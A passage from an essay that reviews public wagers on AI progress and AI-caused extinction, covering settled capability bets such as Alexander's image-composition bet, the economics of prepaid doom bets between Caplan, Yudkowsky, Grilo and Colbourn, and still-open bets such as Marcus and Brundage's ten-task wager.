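There is no sign that anyone has since run the full test, or that Caplan has conceded or paid. He owes nothing until the AI passes, so he isn't in default. AI models have improved so much since 2023 that the likely winner is clear enough to count this bet as determined, though on a strict reading it stays open until all six exams are done.

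Barnett conceded his own bet from a similar position. The page for Manifold's play-money prediction market *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* showed an 8% chance of winning for Barnett and Besiroglu in early 2025 and 7% for Caplan. Barnett had conceded long before then, while Caplan had not. Neither broke the norm, since Caplan's oath requires a loser to admit defeat and he hasn't formally lost. But a bettor who waits until the deadline keeps the use of the money and a small chance of winning, so Barnett's early concession is stronger evidence of good faith than anything Caplan has yet had to do in this bet.

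### Five pictures for $100

Alexander's bet arose from his attempt in June 2022 to design stained glass windows with DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator. The model often drew the right objects in the wrong arrangement. When he asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, for example, the astronaut might end up with the lipstick. Marcus had been arguing that compositionality, the ability to combine parts correctly, was very hard for AI models. Alexander expected the problem to go away after a few months of research. A reader, Vitor, thought that truly solving it would be as hard as building human-level AI, and offered to bet.

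Alexander and Vitor agreed on five prompts describing odd scenes, including a llama with a bell on its tail and, in stained glass, a raven on a woman's shoulder with a key in its mouth. On 1 June 2025 they would give the prompts to the best model they could get access to and generate ten images for each. Alexander would win $100 if, for at least three of the prompts, one of the ten images was correct "in every particular". Otherwise Vitor would win $100. Gwern, the writer who also helps to maintain the LessWrong list of bets, would judge any disagreement.

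Three months later, in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, Alexander claimed victory. He had persuaded Google to run the prompts through Imagen, an unreleased model, and judged that it got three right: the llama, a cat in a top hat, and a farmer in a cathedral with a red basketball. Google's Parti model got only two, because its third correct image was the eleventh it produced, one over the limit.

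Imagen would not draw people, so Alexander replaced every human in the prompts with a robot. In 2022 he wrote that this change was not in the original bet, and in 2025 he wrote that he and Vitor had agreed to it. It is unclear whether they agreed before or after he saw the pictures. He also gave the robot farmer some leeway because it was wearing a small hat.

Many readers thought Alexander had judged the images too generously. Edwin Chen, who ran the data-labelling company Surge, had his professional raters check them, and they accepted only the one of the cat. The bell on the llama's tail looked more like a globe, the robot didn't look much like a farmer, and the basketball was closer to orange than red. Alexander withdrew his claim and agreed to wait until 2025.

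Surge's raters tried again in January 2024 with newer models and accepted two prompts, one short of a win. Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022) therefore resolved to "No", although its forecasters had put the chance at 90%. Late in 2024, in *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3*, a LessWrong user gave Google's Imagen 3 four out of five after generating only four images per prompt. Alexander gave a set of Imagen 3 images from that December three out of five. Either score would have been enough to win, but he couldn't reach Chen for a ruling, so he let the bet run to its deadline.

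Alexander reports in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* that on 1 June 2025 a reader ran the prompts through ChatGPT's 4o model, which got all five right at the first attempt. Gwern agreed that Alexander had clearly won and accepted the basketball as red because the whole picture had a yellow tint.

Alexander ended the post by telling Vitor that he owed him $100 and should email him. There seems to be no record of Vitor conceding or paying. Gwern's ruling leaves no doubt about the debt, so the bet counts as settled, with payment unconfirmed.

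An outside judge made a large difference here. Alexander had counted three correct scenes where Surge's raters counted one, and if Vitor had taken his word, Vitor would have paid for a bet he hadn't lost. Alexander announced both the challenge and its result to the same readers who had seen his premature claim, which counts in his favour. It also helped that the two had named a judge in advance.

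In *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus agrees that Alexander won the bet but disputes his conclusion that AI has mastered compositionality. The prompts had been public for three years, so developers could have trained their models on them or on similar examples. Marcus made up a new scene with five characters, including a one-armed person and a bear with three heads, and 4o got it wrong four times in a row. Alexander had also found that a more complicated picture of a fox led to a failure. He thinks these failures resemble the limits of human working memory, while Marcus thinks they reveal a basic flaw in the models.

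Vitor had agreed to the five prompts as a fair test when every model was failing them, so Marcus's objections don't affect who owes the $100. Marcus is right, though, that success on five published prompts is weak evidence of a general skill.

### Olympiad gold without a stake

Without evidence of a stake, the disagreement between Christiano and Yudkowsky about the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) counts as a pair of unstaked forecasts, though people often call it a bet. Christiano gave an AI less than an 8% chance of winning gold by the 2025 contest, and Yudkowsky put the probability above 16%. Neither of them mentioned money in the passages quoted in the description of Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*.

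They could easily have bet. Suppose Yudkowsky had staked $12 on gold against $88 from Christiano, which implies a probability of 12%. By his own estimate of 16%, Yudkowsky's expected gain in dollars would have been

0.16 × 88 − 0.84 × 12 = 4.

At 8%, Christiano would also have expected to gain $4. In the event he would have owed $88.

In July 2025, Google and OpenAI both announced that experimental models had solved five of the six problems, for 35 points out of 42. According to Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025), that was just enough for gold. The contest's coordinators marked Google's answers, while OpenAI had three former medallists mark its model's work. Christiano had separately given a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem at one of these contests. Under his rule for choosing that problem, the hardest in 2025 was the sixth, which neither model solved.

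One way to compare the two forecasts is to ask how much probability each gave to what happened. Taking the figures as exactly 8% and 16%, Yudkowsky's advantage in bits is

log₂(0.16 / 0.08) = 1.

If no AI had won gold, the advantage would have gone to Christiano, but it would have been much smaller:

log₂(0.92 / 0.84) ≈ 0.13.

The difference in size is fair because, going by those figures, both men thought gold was unlikely, and when an unlikely event doesn't happen, we learn little about exactly how unlikely it was. Averaged over many such questions, Yudkowsky's figure would score better than Christiano's if such events happened more than about 11.6% of the time.

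One bit means that Yudkowsky gave the result twice the probability that Christiano did. Someone who had trusted the two equally on this subject should now favour Yudkowsky by about two to one. This is evidence, but far too little to settle their broader disagreement about how AI will develop.

Luck may also have played a part. Epoch AI points out that an IMO paper usually has two hard problems, while the 2025 paper had only one, which was exceptionally hard. The other five were no harder than problems AI systems could already solve. The models might have missed gold on a more typical paper, although the gold threshold also tends to fall when the problems are harder. Both forecasters had to allow for an unusual paper, so this doesn't change the outcome, but it is a reason not to read too much into it.

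Christiano helped prevent a dispute over the terms. Early in 2025, traders on Manifold were arguing about whether an AI could qualify by solving the 2024 paper after the event. Some said this would show the same ability, provided the model had never seen the problems. Others pointed out that the original forecast was about an AI built before the contest. Christiano told them that he would judge only by the 2025 contest, with a system built beforehand, and that he expected Yudkowsky to agree. He said so months before anyone knew the result, whereas the argument over Alexander's robots came after the pictures.

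The market was to resolve to "Yes" if either man acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. It resolved on 9 December, but it is unclear whether both have publicly acknowledged the result. Christiano owes nothing either way, and an acknowledgement would be a courtesy.

### Whether losers pay

In these cases, money has come due on three agreed bets, the two that Barnett and Besiroglu conceded and the one that Vitor lost. One payment has a source and the other two are unconfirmed. Even if all three were paid in full, the sample would be too small to tell us much, because if half of all losers defaulted, all three would still pay one time in eight.

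The people involved were also unusually likely to pay. They had chosen to bet in public, under names known in their community, for sums between $100 and $500. Refusing to pay would have harmed their reputations by more than the money was worth. We can't infer from these bets how someone would behave after losing $50,000, or after losing to a stranger.

A default would probably attract more attention than a payment, because an unpaid winner has a reason to complain. None of the winners here seems to have accused anyone of refusing to pay, which is weak evidence that the losers honoured their bets. It doesn't rule out defaults on other bets. Hanson and others on the roster may have settled bets on AI that few people noticed, and some bets end without a clear loser, as the StarCraft wager with Brundage did.

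Caplan's older bets on other subjects offer some further evidence. In Econlib's *I Lose a Bet with Bryan Caplan*, the loser of a 2011 wager on education statistics describes working out for himself that he had lost. He could have said nothing, because Caplan had misremembered the end date and thought they had another year to wait. In a comment under Econlib's *Steyn on Our EU Bet* (2020), David Henderson congratulated Caplan and said that he himself had paid well before "Mark" did. An outsider who checked before Mark paid would have mistaken the delay for a default.

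In the AI cases, every loser had expected less from AI than their opponent, so these cases also can't show whether people who predict rapid progress pay when it fails to arrive. None of the cases includes a payment by anyone on the roster. Alexander won his bet, Christiano and Yudkowsky apparently staked nothing on the Olympiad, and Caplan has until January 2029.

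## Bets on human extinction in which the sceptic pays first

A pessimist who won an ordinary bet on human extinction could not collect. In a *prepaid bet*, the sceptic therefore pays at the start, and the pessimist returns the money with a premium if people are still alive at the deadline. A pessimist who turns out to be right can spend the money before the disaster.

In a 2012 Econlib post, Garett Jones, an economist at George Mason University, called this kind of bet an "uninsurance policy", because the pessimist receives money up front and repays it only if the disaster doesn't happen. He suggested that someone who expected disaster within 12 years could take $1 now and promise to repay $2, or perhaps $4 if they had no collateral. These terms equal annual interest rates of about 5.9% and 12.2%. Jones thought the hard part would be persuading the sceptic that the pessimist would repay.

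### Caplan and Yudkowsky

Caplan announced the best-known prepaid bet in January 2017, after sending Yudkowsky $100 by PayPal. Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for American consumer prices, unless "nonaligned" AI has ended the world before 1 January 2030. "Nonaligned" roughly means that humans don't control the AI and it doesn't share their values. Jones suggested a similar price for a contract with collateral, but Caplan has no collateral.

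Caplan wins if any biological humans are still "running around on the surface of the Earth". One reader pointed out that even a nuclear war started by AI probably wouldn't be enough for Yudkowsky to win. Caplan also wins if someone who controls an AI deliberately uses it to end the world, but he probably couldn't collect, so he said he would have accepted the same odds on the end of the world from any cause. If Caplan dies before 2030, his heirs can claim the money. Yudkowsky's main heir takes on the debt only if the inheritance is worth more than $200.

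Yudkowsky's motive makes the bet hard to interpret. In a comment under the announcement, he wrote that he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars each in 2016 while Caplan kept winning, so he asked to bet on the end of the world to exploit Caplan's talent for winning and his own for losing. He stressed that the bet did not necessarily reflect a firm view about the date, but added that survival until 2030 had seemed the most he could reasonably ask for.

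One of the two bets he lost in 2016 was against AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, in its match with the champion Lee Sedol. Like the losers in the settled cases, he had underestimated AI. He didn't name his opponent, publish the terms or mention payment, so the bet falls outside the count, but it shows that at least one person on the roster has staked far more on AI in private than in most of the public bets.

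Yudkowsky had also accepted prepayment twice before, according to the registry kept by gwern and colleagues. In 2008 a LessWrong user called Unknown paid him $10. The bet has no deadline, and Yudkowsky owes Unknown $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone builds a superintelligent AI without trying to make it friendly and the world doesn't end. Ignoring interest, Yudkowsky should expect to gain if he gives that outcome less than a 1% chance.

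In 2012 another user, MixedNuts, paid Yudkowsky $100 in exchange for $200 in 2112, again adjusted for inflation, if the world is still recognisable (for example, if people still fall ill, grow old and work). Yudkowsky could therefore win through extinction or because technology had cured ageing. The premium is about 0.7% a year, so if he could earn 2% a year after inflation, he would make a profit even if he were certain to lose. We can therefore infer almost nothing about his beliefs from the bet. It falls outside the count because its terms don't mention AI.

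### Colbourn's two bets

The largest prepaid bet began as a disagreement over where to donate. Grilo (2024), in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, explains that 78% of his donations had gone to a fund that mainly supports AI safety, but he had come to think animal welfare was a better use of money. He guessed the risk of human extinction was one in ten million a year. Greg Colbourn thought AI of roughly human ability was at most five years away and that there was about a 90% chance of doom if it arrived.

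Vasco Grilo gave €10,000 to PauseAI, a campaign group that Colbourn supports. If Colbourn or any of his heirs is alive at the end of 2027, Colbourn must pay Grilo, or an organisation of Grilo's choice, the following amount in January 2028:

€20,000 × (US consumer price index for December 2027 / index for April 2024).

Nobody can know the exact sum until the December 2027 index comes out. If American prices rose by an average of 3% a year over those 44 months, Colbourn would owe about €22,300. Grilo currently wants the money to go to The Humane League, an animal welfare charity.

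The condition about heirs makes this a bet on extinction from any cause. The terms are also much simpler than those from 2017, since nobody would have to decide whether an AI was "aligned" or who controlled it.

Colbourn's second bet was with Caplan. Caplan (2026), in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, reports paying him $250 on the same terms as in 2017. Colbourn, whose name Caplan spells "Colburn", will repay $500 plus inflation if the world hasn't ended by 1 January 2030. Caplan thinks this is a much better deal than his first because he expects to double his money in less than four years. He also argues that AI has developed faster since 2017 than most people expected, so people who fear extinction should now be even more confident that Caplan will lose.

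Caplan writes that Yudkowsky has "legions of disciples" but that nobody else had tried to make the same bet with Caplan until Colbourn. That may not be quite right. Before agreeing to the bet with Grilo in 2024, Colbourn said he had tried to interest Caplan without success, and asked anyone in contact with Caplan to pass on the idea. Caplan may never have heard about it. Even so, he had only one new challenger in nine years, and Colbourn had already bet with Grilo.

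### What probability the terms imply

If we ignore interest, the pessimist in each of these three bets risks losing as much as they could gain, so the implied probability of extinction is 50%. Interest lowers that figure because a debt due in several years costs less than the same debt due today.

Let p be the probability of extinction before the deadline, r the real interest rate and T the number of years. For each $1 received now, the pessimist has a 1 − p chance of owing $2 at the deadline. The expected gain in today's money is

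1 − 2(1 − p)/(1 + r)^T,

and the pessimist expects to come out ahead if

p > 1 − (1 + r)^T/2.

For the 2017 bet, T is about 13. At a real interest rate of 2%, (1.02)^13 is about 1.29, so the break-even probability is 1 − 0.65, or 35%. The table compares this with the later bets.

| Bet | Paid first | Owed, before inflation | Real cost per year | Break-even at 2% interest | Break-even at 5% interest |
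|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan–Yudkowsky, 2017 | $100 | $200 | 5.5% | 35% | 6% |
| Grilo–Colbourn, 2024 | €10,000 | €20,000 | 21% | 46% | 40% |
| Caplan–Colbourn, 2026 | $250 | $500 | about 21% | 46% | 40% |

The last row assumes a term of 3.6 years. Any starting date from January to early October 2026 would put the cost between 19% and 24% a year and shift the break-even points by little more than a percentage point.

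Whether the 2017 bet favours a pessimist depends heavily on the interest rate assumed. A pessimist who could otherwise earn 5% a year would gain by accepting Caplan's money if they put the probability of extinction above 6%. Caplan described it as mainly a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%, since at that rate he could double his money without betting. He thought such high rates very unlikely, but still far more likely than Yudkowsky's doomsday.

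Hanson had identified this problem in 2007, when Yudkowsky proposed a market in which people who expected a later apocalypse would pay people who expected an earlier one, and the payments would reverse if the early date passed. Hanson replied that the prices would mostly reflect interest rates, which combine people's preference for money sooner with their doubts about repayment. In the discussion under *Betting on bad futures*, a LessWrong post about Jones's proposal, Yudkowsky conceded that Hanson's objection looked decisive and that he should simply have said "Oops". He asked Caplan for the bet a little over four years after that discussion.

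Hanson's objection is less damaging to the two later bets. They cost the pessimist about 21% a year, far more than an ordinary interest rate, so accepting them is harder to explain without a substantial fear of extinction. But the formula is based on an ordinary return on savings, and Colbourn expected much more. He wrote that if the world survived, his investments in start-ups and cryptocurrency would probably more than double before he had to pay Grilo. The bet also sent money to PauseAI that he might otherwise have had to donate himself. If the money this saved him can double in real terms by the deadline, (1 + r)^T is 2 and the break-even probability is zero. On his own forecast, he could therefore gain from the bet even if he were sure that everyone would live.

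He also thought that a given sum would do far more for PauseAI in 2024 than twice that sum would in 2028. This gave him a good reason to accept the bet, but it makes the bet a worse measure of how likely he thinks extinction is. His stated probability of about 50% is much more informative.

### Whether the pessimist can spend the money

The main objection to prepaid bets is that a pessimist who intends to repay has to set money aside, and so can't enjoy it before the world ends. Yudkowsky raised this with Colbourn, and several of Grilo's readers agreed.

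Suppose a pessimist has €50,000 in savings. Without a bet, she could spend it all before the world ends. If she accepts €10,000 and locks away the €20,000 needed for repayment, she has only €40,000 to spend. If the world ends, the locked money is useless to her, and if it survives, she has to repay twice what she received. She is €10,000 worse off in either case, so no probability of extinction makes the bet worthwhile.

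The simplest reply is that the pessimist needn't set the money aside. In the LessWrong discussion of Jones's idea, readers imagined a pessimist, Alice, who spends everything, and a sceptic, Bob, who foresees this and refuses to lend. One reader answered that Alice could still use her skills to earn the money to repay Bob. The parties could make that easier by setting the repayment date a year after the deadline. This works well for $200, which most professionals can earn quickly, but less well for sums that would take years to earn and might bankrupt the pessimist.

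Collateral can help with larger sums. Gwern pointed out under Jones's post that Alice would lose the use of cash or shares offered as security, but could go on living in a house that secured the debt. She would then have both the house and the borrowed money until the disaster. Colbourn considered using his house this way, but was told that a court probably wouldn't enforce the contract. He also considered an escrow account and a cryptocurrency contract, but both would tie up money, and the cryptocurrency contract would need extra to cover a fall in the market. In March 2025 a member of the Effective Altruism Forum published a legal template for a conditional gift as an alternative to a wager.

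Another reply is that very few pessimists are certain of doom. Colbourn planned to keep about half his money for the long term because he thought there was about a 50% chance of surviving. Someone like that would still have savings at the deadline and could repay the debt from them without cutting her earlier spending. The objection is therefore decisive only against a pessimist who would otherwise spend everything, or who has to set aside new money as security.

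A pessimist who can safely owe money to a sceptic can usually borrow from a bank instead. In a comment on the 2017 announcement, Scott Sumner asked how the bet differed from any other loan, since nobody would have to repay a mortgage after the end of the world either. One of Grilo's readers estimated that Colbourn could borrow €10,000, donate it to PauseAI and repay perhaps €15,000 four years later, even at a high interest rate, instead of €20,000 plus inflation under the bet. The reader thought the true market for such a bet was the market for four-year personal loans. Kokotajlo has also argued that a low-interest loan is better than a prepaid bet, though he has accepted prepayment in a bet on how soon AI will match human abilities.

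Colbourn answered that banks wouldn't lend to him because he had no stable income. The loans he could get, secured on cryptocurrency, cost about 10% a year, and the rate could rise. He also said his main aim was to show publicly how serious he was about AI risk, and nobody notices a personal loan. That reason would apply even to someone with excellent credit, who might borrow more cheaply from a bank than through a bet.

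Both sides can agree to terms for a bet on extinction, and both can expect to benefit. It is much harder to design a bet that a pessimist would prefer to a loan for purely financial reasons. Some people have suggested betting on protective policies instead, such as a moratorium on new data centres. A pessimist who bet that the policy would pass would win in a world where the money was more likely to be useful. Such a bet would be easier to settle, but it would mainly test the bettor's political judgement.

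### Whether the sceptic will get paid

The sceptic in a prepaid bet takes all the risk of default. If extinction seems almost impossible, as it does to Caplan and Grilo, the sceptic does better than investing the money elsewhere if the chance of repayment is greater than

(1 + r)^T/2.

Grilo calculated that he needed at least a 60% chance of repayment for his bet to match investing the money in shares. He assumed that shares would return 5% a year after inflation, or about 20% over the bet's 3.67 years. From what he knew of Colbourn, he expected to receive 90% of the potential benefit, and he put the bet's value to animal charities at about $8,700. That estimate leaves out the roughly €2,000 he could have earned by investing the money, but the bet still looks good for him after subtracting it.

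Caplan's first bet looks worse by the same standard. If he could have earned 5% in shares, he would have needed to be 94% sure that Yudkowsky would still remember the debt and pay it after 13 years. At a 2% return, he would have needed to be only 65% sure. One reader of Caplan's announcement thought the most important question about the bet was whether both sides would remember it and bother to settle. Caplan's second bet needs only about a 60% chance of repayment, even against a 5% return, because its term is much shorter.

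The pessimist's beliefs also affect the risk of default. Another of Caplan's readers suspected that Yudkowsky's reliability as a debtor was connected to his devotion to his cause. One of Grilo's readers explained why even a sincere and altruistic pessimist might default. If he survives to the deadline but still expects disaster soon, he might spend the money on trying to prevent it and worry about his reputation later.

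Colbourn rejected this reasoning. He said that only an "immoral sociopath" would ignore the disgrace of failing to pay, and that people who damage common goods for short-term gain were part of the reason AI was so dangerous. Grilo found Colbourn's altruism reassuring, and expected that he wouldn't be much more desperate in 2027 because the world would look about as risky as it had in 2024. That forecast may be wrong, but Colbourn made his promise under his own name to a community whose opinion he values, which seems better protection than the paper contract he could not arrange. No repayment is due before January 2028, so none of the three sceptics' claims has been tested.

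### Why believers in doom don't borrow more

Caplan ends his 2026 post by saying he has never met a believer in AI doom who claimed to be borrowing heavily to enjoy their final years. He thinks they obviously would if they took their view seriously. A reader wondered why believers don't bet him much larger sums. Tyler Cowen has made a related challenge about financial markets. The blog post *Betting on AI risk* describes two common answers, that believers did act by buying shares in the chipmaker Nvidia, and that markets can't price an event nobody can foresee. Buying Nvidia shares is weak evidence of a belief in doom, because someone who expected AI to make everyone rich would have bought them too.

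Caplan's argument is persuasive against someone who is nearly certain that the world will end before 2030 and wants to enjoy the time left. It is weaker against someone who gives a 10% chance. Suppose such a person can borrow for 3.6 years at 8% after inflation and earn 2% on savings. By the same reasoning as before, the loan pays in expectation only if the probability of extinction exceeds

1 − (1.02/1.08)^3.6 ≈ 0.19.

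At a 10% chance of extinction, borrowing is a bad idea, however worrying the risk. The date also matters, because a person who thinks superhuman AI would kill everyone but doesn't expect it until the 2040s has no reason to take on debts due in 2030.

Pessimists are also limited in what they can borrow and what they want to buy. Colbourn can't get a bank loan, and many people who work on AI risk would rather spend money on reducing it than on luxuries. Kokotajlo said he didn't need more money to continue his research. But this is only a partial defence, since a person could borrow to donate to a group like PauseAI, and Colbourn took Grilo's bet to fund such a donation. Caplan's question is still fair for people who give extinction before 2030 a probability well above 50%, have good credit and know of useful things to fund. It is unclear how many such people there are.

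### What small stakes and one-sided wins can show

Every public result of these bets will favour the sceptic, however large the danger was, because nobody would be left to record a win for the pessimist. The pessimist also can't win early, unlike someone who bets that AI will reach a milestone. If Caplan collects from both opponents in 2030, his record will include two more wins, but it could never have shown a loss on either bet.

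Humanity's survival to 2030 would still be some evidence for Caplan's view. A pessimist who saw a 35% chance of extinction before 2030 gave survival 65%, while Caplan gave it nearly 100%. After survival, someone who had trusted them equally should favour Caplan by about 1.5 to one. That is less than the two-to-one advantage Yudkowsky gained over Christiano from the Olympiad. Against a pessimist who had put extinction at 50%, Caplan's advantage would also be about two to one. In neither case would survival show that AI is safe after 2030.

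The stakes matter more for what we can learn from the bets now. At a 2% interest rate, a pessimist who gave extinction only a 10% chance but accepted one of these bets to look more worried would expect to lose about $39 on the 2017 terms and about $169 on the 2026 terms. Yudkowsky has wagered thousands of dollars on other questions, so $100 spread over 13 years gives him almost no incentive to be honest about this one. His own explanation suggests that the bet was partly a joke, and there is no reason to treat it as a 35% forecast.

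Grilo's bet would cost the same insincere pessimist about €6,700, a sum much harder to dismiss. Colbourn thought a smaller bet would have attracted less attention because the Caplan–Yudkowsky bet already existed, and he has offered to bet far more. But another of Grilo's readers disliked people accepting financially poor bets for publicity and presenting them as statements of belief. Colbourn denied that his bet was a poor one, given his views on extinction and his investments. He agreed that signalling was his main motive, and said he would rather have bet against someone hostile to concerns about AI than against a fellow effective altruist. His willingness to owe €20,000 is good evidence that he cares a great deal about AI risk, but much weaker evidence that he puts the chance of extinction by 2028 at 50% rather than 20%.

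## Bets still open on AI capability and the economy

At least twelve agreed bets on AI were still open on 4 December 2026, not counting the prepaid bets and Caplan's exam bet with Barnett. Four concern what AI can do and eight its effect on the economy. Five people on the roster have a stake in at least one: Marcus, Hanson, Caplan, Karnofsky and MacAskill.

### Ten tasks by the end of 2027

Marcus has a bet with Brundage, who left OpenAI in October 2024 and expects rapid progress. They published the terms in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* on 30 December 2024. If AI systems can do at least eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will donate $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise Brundage will donate $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses.

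Brundage needs about a 91% chance of winning to break even on average (20,000/22,000), while Marcus needs only about 9%. The two later added a note asking readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds, which is fair because he could expect to gain even if he thought Brundage would probably win.

Both men also promised to donate their own stakes whoever wins, so the result decides only who picks the charities. If Brundage thinks a dollar given to Marcus's charity does 80% as much good as a dollar given to his own, losing would cost him the equivalent of $4,000 and winning would gain him $400, compared with each man giving to his own favourite. He would still need a 91% chance of winning to break even, but he would be risking the equivalent of a fifth of his stake.

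Marcus had proposed the tasks in earlier offers. He and Brundage left out anything that needs a robot, partly because Brundage has paid less attention to robotics.

| Task | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| 1. Follow a new film, including its jokes and plot twists, and answer questions about it | No ruling |
| 2. Do the same for a new novel | No ruling |
| 3. Write short biographies and obituaries of *New York Times* quality without inventing facts | No ruling |
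| 4. Learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours and solve original puzzles in it | No ruling |
| 5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | No ruling |
| 6. Reliably write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description | No ruling; related evidence from mathematics |
| 7. Write Pulitzer-calibre books with little or no human help | No ruling |
| 8. Write Oscar-calibre screenplays with little or no human help | No ruling |
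| 9. Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre discoveries with little or no human help | Strong candidates in mathematics |
| 10. Convert proofs from the mathematical literature into a form a computer can check | Probably feasible |

The evidence is strongest for the tenth task. In August 2026 OpenAI released its model Astra's solutions to ten open mathematical problems. According to a company statement quoted by the blogger Zvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the model then wrote each argument in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Zvi cautioned that a valid Lean proof may not establish exactly what its author claims.

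In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's Claude model had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean and independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checking programs.

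Neither achievement quite meets the terms of the bet. Marcus and Brundage narrowed the task after Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, raised concerns about the original wording. The AI now has to formalise the proofs in 20 papers from different areas, with no failures. The papers may rely only on results that are in libraries of formal mathematics or can be traced back to them with limited extra reading. To formalise someone else's paper, a model has to reconstruct whatever the paper leaves out, which is less of a problem when it formalises its own proof.

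Nobody seems to have run the 20-paper test, but Brundage doesn't need anyone to. The terms require only that a task be technically feasible by the deadline with modest resources, such as $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work. A judge could reasonably decide that this task is already feasible.

The ninth task is harder to judge. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model, of which 719 still stand. The work involved very little human input. According to Zvi (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, the company gave the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, and solutions took three hours of computing on average.

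A weaker version of the Riemann Hypothesis attracted more attention than any other result. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* quotes Rutgers University mathematician Alex Kontorovich as saying the result would have earned a human "an instant Fields Medal". But it was one of the few results that took more than one prompt.

Alpöge's full proof is a greater achievement, but he was more involved in it. In the announcement, which Zvi reproduces in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, he says he guided Claude towards a promising analogy with a simpler problem, and that Claude then "far outpaced" him near the end.

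The judges would also have to decide whether mathematics counts as science, since it has no Nobel Prize, and whether solving an old problem shifts a paradigm. Mathematicians already assumed that the Riemann Hypothesis was true and valued the problem largely because they expected a proof to require new ideas. They have only begun to study the ideas in this proof. In September, before either result, Litt argued in *Daniel Litt* (Li and Litt, 2026) that models could combine known techniques and search enormous spaces but struggled to build theories and find the right questions. On that view, even a proof of a famous conjecture might fall short of a new paradigm.

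The 17 million lines of Lean suggest that length alone is no longer an obstacle to the sixth task. But a proof checker rejects any invalid step, so a model can keep trying until the proof passes. Ordinary software rarely has a check that strict, and a non-expert's description of what a program should do is often incomplete.

Brundage can miss two tasks. Without the ninth, he would need either a Pulitzer-calibre book or an Oscar-calibre screenplay, even if AI did everything else. If the judges accept the ninth and tenth, he can miss both the book and the screenplay, but then he needs all six remaining tasks. If success on each were independent, a 91% chance of getting all six would take more than 98% confidence in each. The same model would probably attempt several of them, so the successes are not independent and the confidence needed is lower. It is still demanding, because the terms require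 reliable work and not just an impressive example.

*Understanding AI* raises the possibility that skill at mathematics doesn't carry over to much else, so that a model could solve the hardest problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. That would favour Marcus. According to *2025 in AI predictions*, he forecast that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025. Neither man seems to have published a score since then, and it is too early to call either the likely winner. They agreed to choose a panel of judges together and to give it months to decide if necessary, so the result may not come until well into 2028.

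### Papers, Turing tests and copied brains

In March 2025, Litt bet Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of Mechanize, which builds training environments for AI, on whether AI would be able to write outstanding mathematics papers without human guidance by 2030. Litt gave odds of three to one, so Besiroglu breaks even on average if he has a 25% chance of winning.

Besiroglu and Litt describe the test differently. Besiroglu (2025), in *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k*, describes number theory papers at the level of the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, with up to $100,000 of computing per paper and a deadline of March 2030. Litt's version, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026), requires papers comparable to "the best few" published in 2025. Litt's wording is stricter, because the *Annals* publishes many more than a few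 papers a year. He is also the judge, so his reading will probably prevail.

In February 2026, eight months before OpenAI's release, Litt wrote that he now expected to lose. The release included several results in number theory. The weaker Riemann result may not qualify, because OpenAI says it spent millions of dollars on computing for the most famous problems, which include the Riemann Hypothesis. The cheaper results are better evidence for Besiroglu. Together with Litt's forecast, they make the winner clear enough to count this bet as determined. But although Litt said he expected to lose, he doesn't seem to have conceded or issued a ruling.

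Besiroglu may also have a bet with Mike Knoop, a co-founder of ARC Prize, a competition built around abstract puzzles. The bet would set deep learning, which trains a neural network on examples, against program synthesis, which searches for a short program that explains them. The only public evidence of it seems to be the title of a prediction market on Manifold, where traders strongly favoured Besiroglu in early 2025. It can't be counted without published stakes or terms.

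In 2002 Ray Kurzweil, an inventor, bet Mitch Kapor, a software entrepreneur, $10,000 at Long Bets that a computer would pass a Turing test by 2029. A panel of judges will try to tell the machine from human volunteers in long typed interviews. Nobody appears to have held the official test yet.

Hanson has an open bet with Joshua Fox on whether the machines that eventually hold most of the world's computing power will be *ems*, meaning software copies of human brains, or AI that people designed from scratch. The registry kept by gwern and colleagues lists a stake of $3,000, which tracks the S&P 500. Hanson has written a book about a society of ems and presumably took that side. Today's language models are not based on brain scans, which makes his position look worse than it did, but the bet has no fixed deadline and stays open until machines hold most of the computing power.

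### Three definitions of explosive growth

Barnett, who won credit for paying early when he lost to people with shorter timelines, is now betting on rapid economic change. In July 2023 he made a bet with Caplan, who gives the terms in *Explosive Growth Bet*. Barnett wins if real (inflation-adjusted) gross world product rises more than 30% above its previous yearly peak in any year before 2043. He stakes $500 against Caplan's $2,000, so he breaks even on average if his chance of winning is 20%.

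Barnett had already made a similar bet with Ted Sanders, staking $1,000 against Sanders's $4,000. Barnett can also win that bet if world energy consumption exceeds its previous yearly peak by more than 30%.

He argues that AI can expand the workforce much faster than people can raise children. Factories can build more computers, anyone can copy software, and improving the software makes every copy more productive. He accepts that physical limits will eventually slow growth, but thinks they may not do so until growth is extremely fast by current standards.

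Caplan replied that Barnett was overestimating the technology because he was concentrating on it. He thinks shortages of resources, slow distribution and politics will hold AI back however good it becomes. As examples, he gave building permits, which can take a decade to get, and the regulations that have stifled nuclear power. An AI might give excellent advice on persuading regulators, but he believes anyone's power to persuade is limited. A reader answered that countries that refused to be persuaded might lose out to those that agreed.

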